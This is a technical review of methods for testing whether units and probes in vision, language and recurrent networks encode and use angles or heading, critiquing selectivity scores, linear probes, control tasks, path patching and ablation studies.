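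Three of the six networks are DINOv3 models of different sizes, and RSS curves within a family are usually alike, so the evidence is closer to four independent cases than six. The paper reports no significance test. Its account of MAE is also hard to reconcile with the result. If MAE's RSS is still rising at the last block, following the rule would mean fine-tuning only that block, but the paper reports that performance falls sharply when fine-tuning starts close to the last block.

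Even a perfect match would not show that the tasks depend on orientation-selective units. Fine-tuning changes all the units in a block, selective or not. The RSS may peak where the network moves from general visual features to more specialized ones, and that transition could determine the best starting block. Testing the selective units would require removing them and measuring performance. Neither the main text nor the appendices report such an experiment.

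### Heading in networks that recognize objects

Neuroscientists have identified cells in animal brains that respond to heading, location or nearby walls, and many believe these cells underlie navigation. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) extended the comparison with untrained networks by asking whether similar units would also appear in networks that had never learned to navigate.

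Luo and colleagues built a virtual laboratory and placed a simulated agent at 289 locations on a 17 by 17 grid. At each location the agent took 24 pictures, turning 15° between them, which gives 6,936 views. They fed the views one at a time to two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They tested each network with the weights it had learned for object recognition and again with random weights.

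The paper measures heading tuning by averaging each unit's response over all locations for each of the 24 headings, then calculating the resultant vector length. Many units met the criteria for head-direction cells, and many also responded to location. Untrained networks contained such units too. The paper gives a cutoff of 0.5 for its wall-tuning score but none for the vector length, so it is hard to judge how strong the heading tuning had to be for a unit to qualify.

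The views also contained enough information to decode the heading. Luo and colleagues trained a linear regression on the activations from 30% of the locations (about 87) and tested it on the rest. It predicted the heading, location and distance to the nearest wall much better than guesses that didn't use the images. This held for trained and untrained networks, although untrained VGG-16 did somewhat worse than trained VGG-16.

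These baselines are easy to beat because every picture contains clues to the agent's heading. A regression on the raw pixels would have been a better comparison, since it would show whether the networks make heading easier to decode than it is from the pixels themselves. The decoder also seems to treat heading as an ordinary number, with 0° and 345° far apart, so its errors may understate how much information about heading the networks contain. Predicting the cosine and sine of the heading would avoid this.

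A unit can look like a head-direction cell here because it responds to an object on a wall. The agent moves within a square 2 units wide, and the paper places the walls between 2.8 and 5.55 units from its centre. Suppose a window sits on the farthest wall, directly opposite the centre of the square. As the agent moves, the window's direction changes by at most about 12° either way, which is less than the 15° between neighbouring views. A window detector would therefore have nearly the same preferred heading everywhere. If the window were on the nearest wall, its direction would change by up to 29° either way, and the detector's preferred headings would visibly converge on it. Taube and colleagues checked for this kind of convergence in rats.

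### Decoding without the most tuned units

Luo and colleagues next tested whether the decoder depended on the tuned units. They ranked the units by heading selectivity, excluded the most selective and trained a new decoder on the rest. The decoding error barely changed, even when they excluded a large proportion of the units. Excluding the same number at random had a similar effect. They found the same for units tuned to location and to walls.

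Excluding the units with the largest coefficients in the original decoder hurt decoding more than excluding the most selective units, though a new decoder could still recover some information after losing many of them. The most useful units for decoding were therefore not simply the most selective ones.

A unit with no heading tuning can be useful because it cancels interference in another unit. Suppose h is the cosine of the heading and p depends only on the agent's location. Unit A responds with h + 3p, and unit B responds with p. After averaging over locations, A is tuned to heading and B is not. But the decoder needs both to recover h:

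h = A − 3B

B has the larger coefficient, and without it the decoder could not separate heading from location, but a ranking by selectivity would put B last. Ranking by coefficient also has a weakness, because coefficients depend on the scale of each unit. A unit with very small activations needs a large coefficient to make the same contribution.

In a shorter conference paper, Luo and colleagues call the exclusion of tuned units "lesioning". They withheld those units' activations from the decoder and let it learn new weights for the rest, but left the network itself intact. In neuroscience, a lesion damages the brain itself, and the animal has to manage with what is left. If the retrained decoder performs as well as before, the excluded units were redundant, meaning that the other units held the same information.

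We can't infer from redundancy which units the network uses. Suppose units C and D both hold the cosine of the heading, but the next layer reads only C. If we exclude C and retrain the decoder, it reads the cosine from D and loses no accuracy. If we instead set C to zero inside the network, the next layer loses the cosine completely, because its fixed weights take no input from D. A decoder can also rely heavily on a unit that the rest of the network doesn't use.

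The study therefore shows that information about heading is spread widely across the units, and that high selectivity is a poor guide to which units a decoder needs. It can't show whether the networks use heading, because none of them had to report a heading or find a route. Zeroing the tuned units could have shown whether object recognition depends on them, but not whether the networks use heading.

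### The reviewers' objections

In its editorial assessment of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, eLife called the findings important but the direct evidence incomplete. One concern was that the units were responding to visual details of the room. The first of three reviewers noted that the walls near the agent had strong oriented patterns that differed between views, so ordinary orientation detectors might have been enough to identify the heading, and the result might not hold in another room.

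The same reviewer pointed out that head-direction cells in rodents keep working in the dark. The networks can't do this because in complete darkness every view is the same black image, so every unit's tuning curve would be flat.

The third reviewer argued that the tuning was weaker and less pure than in brains. The responses of most head-direction cells depend on heading and little on location, but those of the paper's example units also varied considerably with location. The reviewer added that when researchers move a prominent landmark, the preferred headings of an animal's cells rotate together, including those of cells that respond when the animal faces away from the landmark. Units that respond separately to what is in view would not do this, because moving a landmark in the virtual room would change only the responses to views that contained it.

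This reviewer also questioned whether decoding was a good test of navigation. A decoder can often recover a location from many weakly tuned units, whether or not those units help an animal navigate. The reviewer said the researchers would have to give the network a navigation task and then damage the tuned units to support the claim that these units have no special role. Luo and colleagues had also compared their networks with brains only informally. Showing that a null model produces some heading tuning is not enough, because the tuning in brains may still be much stronger.

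The second reviewer was more favourable but objected that training a decoder to predict location had turned the system into one for navigation. This objection is weaker than the others, since the training changed only the decoder, not the network's weights. Luo and colleagues replied that linear decoders are standard in neuroscience and that decoding also worked with untrained networks.

In response to the broader criticisms, they said that their networks were a null model, not a proposed model of the brain. The networks were meant to show that researchers need more than a tuning criterion before they assign a special role to a type of cell. The reviews give good reasons to prefer this more modest claim to the paper's own claim that intuitive notions of cell type should be "relegated to history".

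In their reply, Luo and colleagues promised new experiments with blurred images, different rooms and changed surroundings. These would address the concern about visual details, but the plan did not include a navigation task. In December 2025, eLife still listed the paper as "Not revised".

### Using an untrained network as a null model

A fair comparison of trained and untrained networks changes only the weights and keeps the same architecture, images, selectivity score and rule for choosing the stripe width. Testing several sets of random weights shows how much the result varies by chance. If the units are sparse autoencoder features, the untrained network also needs its own autoencoder.

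The comparison should cover the whole distribution of scores as well as the number of units that pass a threshold. Suppose 60% of units pass in the untrained network and 65% in the trained one, while the average vector length rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Counting units would then miss most of the effect of training. Counting can also exaggerate the effect, if training pushes many units just over the threshold without making them much more selective.

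If a trained network scores higher than the untrained ones, that is good evidence that training increased the tuning, but it doesn't show why. The network may use the angle, or the tuning may be a side effect of learning something else, such as recognizing objects with straight edges.

A trained network may use angle even if its units score no higher on angle selectivity than those of an untrained network. Suppose researchers freeze a network's first layer at its random starting weights and train only the later layers. The first layer's tuning curves will be identical before and after training, so comparing them will show no effect of training. But the later layers may have learned to read orientation from those random units, and the network could fail without them.

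## What can be decoded about angles from language models

A language model usually receives an angle as text, such as "turn left by 90 degrees". To test whether the model's activations contain the angle, researchers train a decoder, usually called a probe, to predict the angle from those activations. But a probe can succeed just by recognizing the words that state the angle.

### Building a probe for an angle

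A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations. For a circular variable, researchers usually train one such sum to predict the cosine and another to predict the sine:

c = u · x + a and s = v · x + b

Here x is the activation vector, and training sets the weight vectors u and v and the constants a and b. The predicted angle is the direction of the point (c, s) from the origin. The error is the shorter distance around the circle between the predicted and true angles, so random guesses are off by 90° on average.

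Researchers can also divide the circle into classes, such as north, east, south and west. The probe then has one weight vector per class and picks the class with the highest score.

A probe's result can depend on its form. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to predict the first digit of its answer as it added three-digit numbers. A probe that treated the ten digits as a cycle and read the digit as an angle in a plane reached about 92% accuracy in the last few layers, as did a classifier and a small neural network. A linear regression on the digit itself did poorly at every layer, even though the information was there.

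Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, decoded a compass direction from a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. The model's input lists the origin, the destination and the moves so far. They grouped rides into 16 bins by the direction from the taxi to its destination, calculated a characteristic activation vector for each bin, and combined these vectors into a plane. At layer 16, the direction read from this plane had a median error of 18.1° on held-out rides.

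No token in the input states the direction from the taxi to the destination, so the probe could not have read it from a word. But the probe might have done part of the calculation itself. If the activations held the coordinates of the taxi and the destination separately, a linear probe could subtract one pair from the other to get the direction. It therefore matters that Beckmann and colleagues also altered the plane to test whether the model uses it.

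Sun and colleagues checked whether their probes were doing the addition themselves. Probes at layer 5 could already decode the digits of both input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but only probes at much later layers could decode the sum accurately. The probes were therefore not simply adding the inputs.

### Control tasks and a second meaning of "selectivity"

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as

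selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes, because the network could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones.

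This selectivity compares a probe's accuracy on two tasks and is unrelated to a unit's tuning. Two probes trained on the same activations can have very different selectivity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best possible model for one is a pure memorizer, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a randomly initialized model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Comparing a probe's accuracy with its control accuracy is still useful for angles, because it tests whether the probe needs more than word identity.

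### Information that the model does not need or use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from a network trained on this version with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for one trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data.

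Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors. When these were random, the accuracies fell to about 63% and 64%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In a simpler experiment, networks had to compare the first letters of two strings. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task.

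A model may also fail to use angle information that its activations contain. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed 12 vision-language models two photographs of an object that had turned about its vertical axis, and asked whether the turn was small, medium or large. The models were right 40.5% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% for guessing. For three of the models, the team trained a linear probe on the final activation vector, from which the model produces its answer. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 100, the probes beat the models' own answers by 17 to 19 points.

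The models seem to encode more about the turn than their answers show. However, the probes were trained on labelled examples of the task and the models were not, which could explain some of the gap between the probes' accuracy and the models'. Wang and colleagues trained another probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to about chance. This makes a leak between training and test examples unlikely, but the test is weaker than a control task. If the labels are random for each example rather than fixed for each word, no probe can predict them better than chance on new examples, however much it memorizes.

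A probe's weights are also a poor guide to what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true. Of the 100 sparse autoencoder features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing shared features changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features aligned only with the probe changed 6%.

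### A study of turning around in text

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) introduces 19,591 text problems about turning around in a room. Each problem names the object in view at the start, then describes two to five turns and the object visible after every turn but the last. The turns are 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° or 360°, to the left or right. The model has to name the object in view after the last turn, or answer "unknown" if it has not faced that way before.

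In one problem, the viewer starts facing a plate. A left turn of 90° reveals a faucet, a right turn of 180° reveals a wardrobe, and a left turn of 360° leaves the wardrobe in view. After another left turn of 90°, the viewer faces the plate again, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model given only the text, answered "unknown".

This model was right on 48.7% of the problems when it answered without reasoning first. Its accuracy fell from 53.3% with two turns to 44.2% with five. Twenty master's students made no mistakes on a sample of 10,000 problems. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B with reasoning switched on, scored 96.6%.

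Always answering "unknown" is a useful baseline for the 48.7% accuracy. If all ten combinations of angle and direction are equally likely at each turn, this strategy would be correct on about 35% of all problems and 48% of those with two turns, almost matching Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the two-turn problems. The model answered "unknown" on 65.8% of all problems, so this answer must have been wrong on at least 31% of all problems, which accounts for about 60% of the model's errors.

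Yang and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the activations at the line break after each description of a turn. One classifier predicted the direction of the turn, another its angle, and a third the viewer's orientation after the turn, measured from the starting view. Accuracy for direction and angle was above 99% in most layers. Orientation was harder to decode at every layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the orientation classifier's accuracy rose over the first 20 layers and fell over the last eight.

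A probe can also predict orientation fairly well from the latest turn alone. It would always be right after the first turn, because that turn alone determines the orientation. Again assuming equally likely turns, it would be right 40% of the time after the second turn and 28% after the third, for an accuracy of 51% over all the turns in the dataset. Only accuracy above this level is evidence that the activations track orientation, and reporting results separately for each turn would make the test much clearer.

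### The heads that affect the answer

To find out which attention heads matter, Yang and colleagues used path patching, which measures the effect of one route through the network. They ran the model on an original prompt and on a copy with the direction of the last turn reversed. They then repeated the original run but gave one head its activation from the reversed run, keeping the components outside the tested route at their original values. For each head they calculated

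effect = (D_patched − D_original) / (D_reversed − D_original)

where D is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the answer to the reversed prompt. The effect is 0 if the head changes nothing and 1 if it moves the scores all the way to those of the reversed run.

The test changes left to right but never changes the stated angle, so it can't show whether a head responds differently to different angles. Reversing a turn of 0°, 180° or 360° leaves the final orientation unchanged, and the test excludes pairs of prompts with the same answer. All the remaining pairs therefore end in a turn of 90° or 270°, with final views opposite each other.

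Only a few heads had a substantial effect, and most of them were in layers 21 to 28. Heads in early layers had almost no effect. But if path patching holds the other heads fixed, it misses any early head that affects the answer through a later one, so the early heads may still help compute the orientation.

The influential heads attend to possible answers, which is not evidence that they are tuned to an angle. Head 22.1 (head 1 in layer 22) attends to all the candidate answers, including "unknown". Heads 23.11 and 26.14 attend mainly to the answer the model then gives. Head 27.14 attends strongly to "unknown", even when the earlier heads have focused on an object. This attention disappeared when "unknown" was replaced in the instructions with "sad" or "cannot", but returned when it was replaced with the Chinese for "unknown", so the head seems to respond to the word's meaning.

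To test the heads, Yang and colleagues effectively removed them by shrinking their weight matrices almost to zero. Accuracy dropped significantly as they removed the most influential heads, but stayed about the same when they removed heads at random. Random heads from the same late layers would have been a stricter control, since early heads had almost no direct effect. Removing head 27.14 alone reduced the share of "unknown" answers from 65.8% to 40.7%, much closer to the 35% of cases where "unknown" is correct. They did not report how removing this head affected accuracy.

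Training only the 32 most influential of the model's 784 heads raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 78.7% and lowered its score on a general reasoning benchmark only slightly, from 49.2% to 48.4%. Training the whole model raised accuracy to 96.3% but lowered the benchmark score to 35.8%. The paper doesn't compare the selected heads with 32 others, so the improvement is weak evidence that the selected heads caused the model's errors.

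Yang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the orientation but fails to connect it with the object seen in that direction. Their results are also compatible with a poor representation of orientation combined with a tendency to answer "unknown". A better test would use only problems where the probe decodes the final orientation correctly. If the model still named the wrong object on many of these, the case for a failed connection would be much stronger.

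### What 99% accuracy means

To reach its 99% accuracy on the turn's angle, the probe only needs to tell five short pieces of text apart, because there are five possible angles and the prompt states the angle just before the line break where the probe reads the activations. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate five tight clusters however they are arranged, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the clusters lie on a circle. Predicting the angle's cosine and sine wouldn't show this either, because a linear probe can usually map five such clusters to any five points.

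A control task for this probe would give each of the five angles a different random label, so that "90" might become "270" and "180" might become "0". The same five weight vectors, in a new order, would predict these labels with the same 99% accuracy, so selectivity as Hewitt and Liang define it would be zero. The model might still represent the angle, but the probe could not distinguish that from a representation of the words.

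Turns of 0° and 360° lead to the same view, but the probe treats them as separate classes. If the activations held only the turn's position on a circle, the probe could not distinguish these two turns, and with five equally common angles its accuracy could not exceed 80%. Its 99% accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain something else, such as the words or the size of the turn. They may also contain its position on a circle, but this experiment cannot show whether they do.

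Classifiers that predict angles can also use shortcuts in images. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) reports that rotating a JPEG photograph also rotates the grid of blocks left by compression. Networks that classified angles learned to use this grid, while those that predicted the angle by regression largely did not.

### Separating the words from the angle

Testing a probe on angles left out of its training would make memorizing a label for each angle word less useful. Researchers could write prompts with 72 angles, 5° apart, train a probe to predict the cosine and sine of most of them, and test it on an arc they left out, such as 100° to 140°, so that the probe never sees a label for "120" in training.

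A probe could predict an angle from the digits in the prompt. For example, it could use only the hundreds digit and predict the middle of the matching range, such as 150° for any angle from 100° to 199°. Its median error over the whole circle would be about 22°, far below the 90° expected from guessing. A fair baseline is therefore a probe trained directly on those digits.

Language models seem to represent numbers by their digits. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained circular probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. With a separate circle for each decimal digit, the probes recovered every digit of a number from Llama 3 8B with 91% accuracy, compared with less than 1% when a single circle represented the entire number. Angles above 360° would help to distinguish a representation of heading from one of digits.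 If the model represents where the turn ends, a probe trained on angles below 360° should give 90° for 450°, whereas a probe that relied on the number's digits or size would not.

Rewording the input is a useful test for probes, as it is for single units. A probe trained on phrases like "90 degrees" should also work on "ninety degrees", "a quarter turn" and "π/2 radians". Levy and Geva report some transfer of this kind, from numerals to number words. If the activations represent the result of a turn, a probe trained only on right turns should give the same answer for "left by 270 degrees" as for "right by 90 degrees".

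The probe's mistakes can also be evidence that the angles lie on a circle. On a circle, small errors should lead to neighbouring angles, and 0° and 360° should be the easiest pair to confuse. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found a circle of weekdays in Mistral 7B, and a probe there should likewise confuse Monday with Sunday more often than with Thursday. A probe with 99% accuracy makes too few mistakes to study, but adding noise to the activations would produce more. With four orientations, two of the three possible wrong answers are neighbours, so the share of errors on neighbours has to be clearly above two-thirds to suggest a circle.

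Researchers have already analyzed models' errors in this way. When Llama 3 8B added several numbers, most of its mistakes changed a single digit. For a correct sum of 833, it was more likely to give 633 or 823 than 831. Levy and Geva took this as a sign that the model works with digits rather than the number's size. In the object-rotation study, people typically confused nearby angles, such as 30° and 45°. Whatever the true angle, the three models that Wang and colleagues examined in detail answered 0°, 90° or 180° at least 92% of the time, and most often 90°.

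## Experiments that remove or replace selective units

A probe can decode an angle that the network never uses. To test whether the network depends on a unit, researchers overwrite the unit's activation while the network runs and measure how the output changes. The later layers keep their original weights and compute the output from the altered activations, whereas Luo and colleagues retrained their decoder.

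### What to put in the unit's place

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over many inputs. Resampling ablation uses the unit's activation on another input chosen at random, and repeats this for many such inputs.

Suppose unit A responds to a heading θ with 10 + 4 cos θ, and the next layer subtracts the constant 10, leaving a value between −4 and 4. Zero ablation changes this value to −10 at every heading. If the network then fails, the cause may be this out-of-range value rather than the loss of heading information. Mean ablation changes the value to 0, which removes the heading information but stays within the normal range.

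For a unit with mean μ and variance v, the average squared change in its activation is μ² + v under zero ablation, v under mean ablation and 2v under resampling. The table compares unit A with unit B, whose activation is 8 at one of eight headings and 0 at the others.

| Replacement | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 108 | 8 |
| Mean | 8 | 7 |
| Random other input | 16 | 14 |

Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation, even though it always makes the smallest average change. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting groups of units to their means lowered accuracy more than setting them to zero, in convolutional networks trained on small photographs. Unit B illustrates a possible reason. It outputs zero at seven of the eight headings and has a mean of 1, so mean ablation sets it to 1 on every input,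 a value it never normally takes.

If two units hold the cosine and sine of a heading, replacing each value with its mean of zero moves the pair to the centre of the unit circle, a point that matches no heading. Resampling keeps the pair on the circle only if both values come from the same input. For example, a heading of 90° gives the pair (0, 1). Taking a new cosine from an input at 180° but keeping the old sine gives (−1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

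Activation patching uses a replacement that the researcher chooses on purpose. In the compass-dial network from the start, it would work as follows:

1. Run the network on a picture in which the arrow points north, and record the answer.
2. Run it on a picture that differs only in that the arrow points east, and record the unit's activation.
3. Run the north picture again, but overwrite the unit with its activation from step 2 and let the later layers recompute.
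4. Measure how far the output has moved from "north" towards "east".

Researchers who patch in only one direction can miss a unit that matters. Suppose the network answers "east" whenever at least one of two units signals east. On the east picture, replacing one unit's value with its value from the north picture doesn't change the answer, because the other unit still signals east. On the north picture, replacing one unit's value with its value from the east picture does change the answer. If the network instead needs both units to signal east, the first patch changes the answer and the second doesn't.

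### Controls for number, layer, activity and task

Almost any network gets worse if enough of it is removed, so the damage from removing selective units needs a comparison. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide a good example from medicine in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*. They asked language models that accept audio to judge whether speakers were cognitively healthy or impaired from their descriptions of a picture. In each model, they selected the 0.5% of MLP neurons whose activation frequency differed most between the two groups. One set of neurons activated more often for healthy speakers and another for impaired speakers. They then zeroed each set and tested the model on recordings of other people.

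For every set, they also zeroed 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Matching by layer is important because the damage from removing neurons depends on which layer they are in. In all three networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, removing units from early layers did more harm than removing them from later ones.

Matching random control sets by number of neurons and layer is not enough, because zeroing a very active neuron changes more than zeroing a nearly inactive one. For their eight strongest sets, Zhao and colleagues therefore drew more random sets, matched for how often the neurons were active and for their average activation. They also tested the models on an unrelated task, identifying the speaker's gender.

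Seven of the 24 sets had a clearly larger effect than the random ones. The other 17 did not, although Zhao and colleagues had chosen them for the kind of difference in activity that a selectivity score measures. In the most striking case, removing the "healthy" neurons from a model called Kimi-Audio changed 88% of its correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16% for random neurons. Six of the eight strongest sets also passed the stricter comparison for activity, and removing the four main sets did not change the answers about gender.

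Linear readouts of the selected neurons separated healthy from impaired speakers much better than the models' own answers did, but readouts of matched random neurons worked about as well. So the information was spread widely, even though a small set of neurons had a large influence on the answer in some models.

The same controls suit units tuned to an angle, but the random units should match the tuned ones in the difference between their highest and lowest responses, as well as in average activation. A unit can have a high vector length even if its response hardly changes. Removing random units with larger responses would then do more damage, and the tuned units would look unimportant. For the compass network, the unrelated task could be naming the arrow's colour.

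*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) shows how to build a control into the input. It tested a Sudoku-solving transformer on 1,000 grids with two cells that could each take only one digit. Mean ablation of the neurons for one cell lowered the probability of its correct digit by 0.59 and barely affected the other cell. An equivalent test for headings would show two dials in one picture and remove the units tuned to the heading of one dial, since general damage should affect the answers for both.

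Zhao and colleagues also warn that, with only two possible answers, any neurons that shift the decision will look specific to one of them. The problem remains with more answers. Suppose a network chooses among eight headings and, once damaged, tends to answer "north" whatever the input. Its accuracy will stay high at north and fall at the other seven headings, no matter which units the researcher removed. A full table of true headings against answers would reveal this bias, but the accuracy at one heading would not.

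### Selectivity for image classes

The best-known ablation studies concern selectivity for categories of image, such as dogs or lorries. Morcos and colleagues scored each unit with

selectivity = (P − R) / (P + R)

where P is its average activation for its preferred class and R is its average for all other classes. This has the form of the two-point OSI, with a different baseline. They removed units one at a time and compared each unit's score with the resulting increase in the network's error.

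A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much harm its removal caused. In a small network that recognized handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095. In a convolutional network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing the others. Measuring selectivity with mutual information gave similar results.

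Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that such tests only show what happens when a network loses a unit it was trained to have. They don't show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. To answer that, they added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalizes selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. In one network, the penalty cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without any loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 percentage points. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. When the penalty reduced selectivity in single units, it mostly fell in combinations of units too, which suggests that it had not simply moved there.

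These networks could evidently classify images without very selective units. But an ordinary network may still rely on its selective units, even if it could have learned to classify images without them.

Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one of 100 classes by 30 points and raises it on each of the others by 0.3, the average barely changes. A later paper, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), measured accuracy on each class separately and found that single units do matter for some classes. Removing single units had effects more concentrated on particular classes than removing randomly rotated directions did. Leavitt and Morcos note, however, that the class whose accuracy falls is not always the one the unit prefers.

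Removing groups of selective units has clearer effects than removing single ones. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* silenced all the face-selective units in a network. The more strongly a type of image normally activated those units, the more its recognition declined (correlation −0.61). Silencing the face-selective units in the first five layers also weakened the sixth layer's response to faces, so the selective units in different layers were functionally connected. In an audio network, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that removing 26 neurons selective for classical music and jazz had a more targeted effect than removing 26 random ones.

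There are exceptions. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance while deleting unselective units lowered it, although networks did best with both kinds. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that, in the deeper half of a vision transformer, removing the activation patterns that best matched a class harmed other classes more than that one. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units are important for learning during the first few passes through the training data, which an ablation in the finished network can't detect.

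### What carries over to angles

Morcos and colleagues left open whether their results apply to features simpler than classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study, Ukita (2018), that suggests they may not. It found that removing units with high orientation selectivity from convolutional networks harmed classification more than removing units with low selectivity. This is plausible because edges at different orientations help to identify almost any object, while a unit that responds only to dogs helps to identify few objects. It would be unwise to assume, without testing, that either the weak correlation for classes or Ukita's result for orientation holds in a new network.

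Angles also differ from classes because neighbouring angles share units, which affects where we should expect the damage. Suppose eight units have preferred headings 45° apart, and each responds with 1 + cos(θ − φ), where φ is its preferred heading. The next layer draws an arrow at each preferred heading, as long as the unit's response, and adds the arrows together. The direction of the sum is the network's estimate, which is exact when all eight units work. After zeroing the unit that prefers 0°, the sum is

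(3 cos θ − 1, 4 sin θ)

At a heading of 0° this is (2, 0), which still points to 0°. At 45° it points to 68°, an error of 23°. If the network's output is rounded to the nearest of the eight headings, 0° is still classified correctly, but 45° is classified as 90°. A researcher who tested only the unit's preferred heading would wrongly conclude that the unit didn't matter. Mean ablation reduces the error at 45° to 8°, and the network then classifies all eight headings correctly. The unit's apparent importance therefore depends partly on the headings tested and the replacement value.

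### Removing features tuned to 0°

A network that scores each angle separately should instead show most of the damage at the preferred angle. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) found this in a transformer trained on recordings of neural activity in mice. The mice had watched stripes drift in one of eight directions, 45° apart, and the transformer had to identify the direction from the recordings. It was right about 45% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

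Freeman and colleagues inserted a sparse autoencoder with 192 features just before the transformer's final linear layer, which lowered accuracy by about 5 points. When they then zeroed the features tuned to 0°, accuracy fell substantially for stripes drifting towards 0° and changed little for the other directions. This held across twelve separately trained autoencoders. The paper calls the eight directions orientations, but stripes drifting towards 0° and 180° have the same tilt. Removing features that encoded only tilt should have lowered accuracy for both, so the removed features seem to have been specific to one direction of motion.

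This is a clear demonstration of selective damage, but the design made it likely. The final layer gives each direction j the score

score(j) = c(j) + Σ w(i, j) z(i)

where z(i) is the activation of feature i, and the constants c and weights w are fixed. Setting a feature to zero lowers the score for direction j by w(i, j) z(i). Freeman and colleagues measured tuning against the transformer's own predicted probabilities rather than the true direction, so the features "tuned to 0°" were those that were active when it was about to answer 0°. Such features will usually have a positive weight for that answer, and removing them makes the answer less likely.

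The experiment therefore shows which features drive the answer at the last step, but provides little evidence about how the transformer extracts direction from the recordings. A stronger test would be to remove features selected for their tuning to the true direction from an earlier layer. It would also help to know which answers replaced 0°. If they were mostly 45° and 315°, the remaining features still encoded the approximate direction.

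### Cutting connections in a network that tracks heading

The strongest evidence about heading comes from a recurrent network trained to track it, described in *Emergence of Functional and Structural Properties of the Head Direction System* (Cueva, Wang and colleagues, 2019). A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at every time step. This one received a starting heading and then only the speed and direction of turning, and it had to report the cosine and sine of the current heading.

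After training, 88 of the network's 100 units were active, and they fell into two classes. "Compass" units were tuned to heading but hardly affected by turning. "Shifter" units were also tuned to heading, but some responded more during clockwise turns and others during counterclockwise turns. The network didn't have this joint tuning before training. Both classes could score high on selectivity for heading alone, even though they turned out to have different functions.

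The connections suggested what each type of unit did. Compass units excited other compass units with similar preferred headings and inhibited those with opposite ones, which could keep a single bump of activity in place. Clockwise shifters excited compass units whose preferred headings lay slightly clockwise of their own, which could push the bump clockwise. Counterclockwise shifters had the opposite offset and could push the bump the other way.

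Cueva and colleagues tested this account by setting the outgoing connections of one class of units to zero while leaving the units in place. When they cut the connections from the compass units, the bump disappeared and the network could no longer report its heading accurately. When they cut the connections from the clockwise shifters, the heading estimate drifted counterclockwise when it should have stayed constant. When they cut the connections from both sets of shifters, the estimate did not drift.

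A simple calculation shows why this happens. Suppose both sets of shifters push with a strength of 1 when the heading is constant, so their effects cancel. Without the clockwise push, the bump drifts counterclockwise. Suppose also that during a turn, the shifters for that direction push with a strength of 3 and the opposing ones with 0.5, so the bump moves at a rate of 2.5. Disconnecting the clockwise shifters during a clockwise turn leaves only the opposing push of 0.5, while disconnecting them during a counterclockwise turn raises the rate from 2.5 to 3. Cueva and colleagues found the same pattern. Without the clockwise shifters, the network was much worse at tracking clockwise turns and moved its estimate too fast during counterclockwise ones. Cutting the connections from the counterclockwise shifters instead impaired its tracking of counterclockwise turns.

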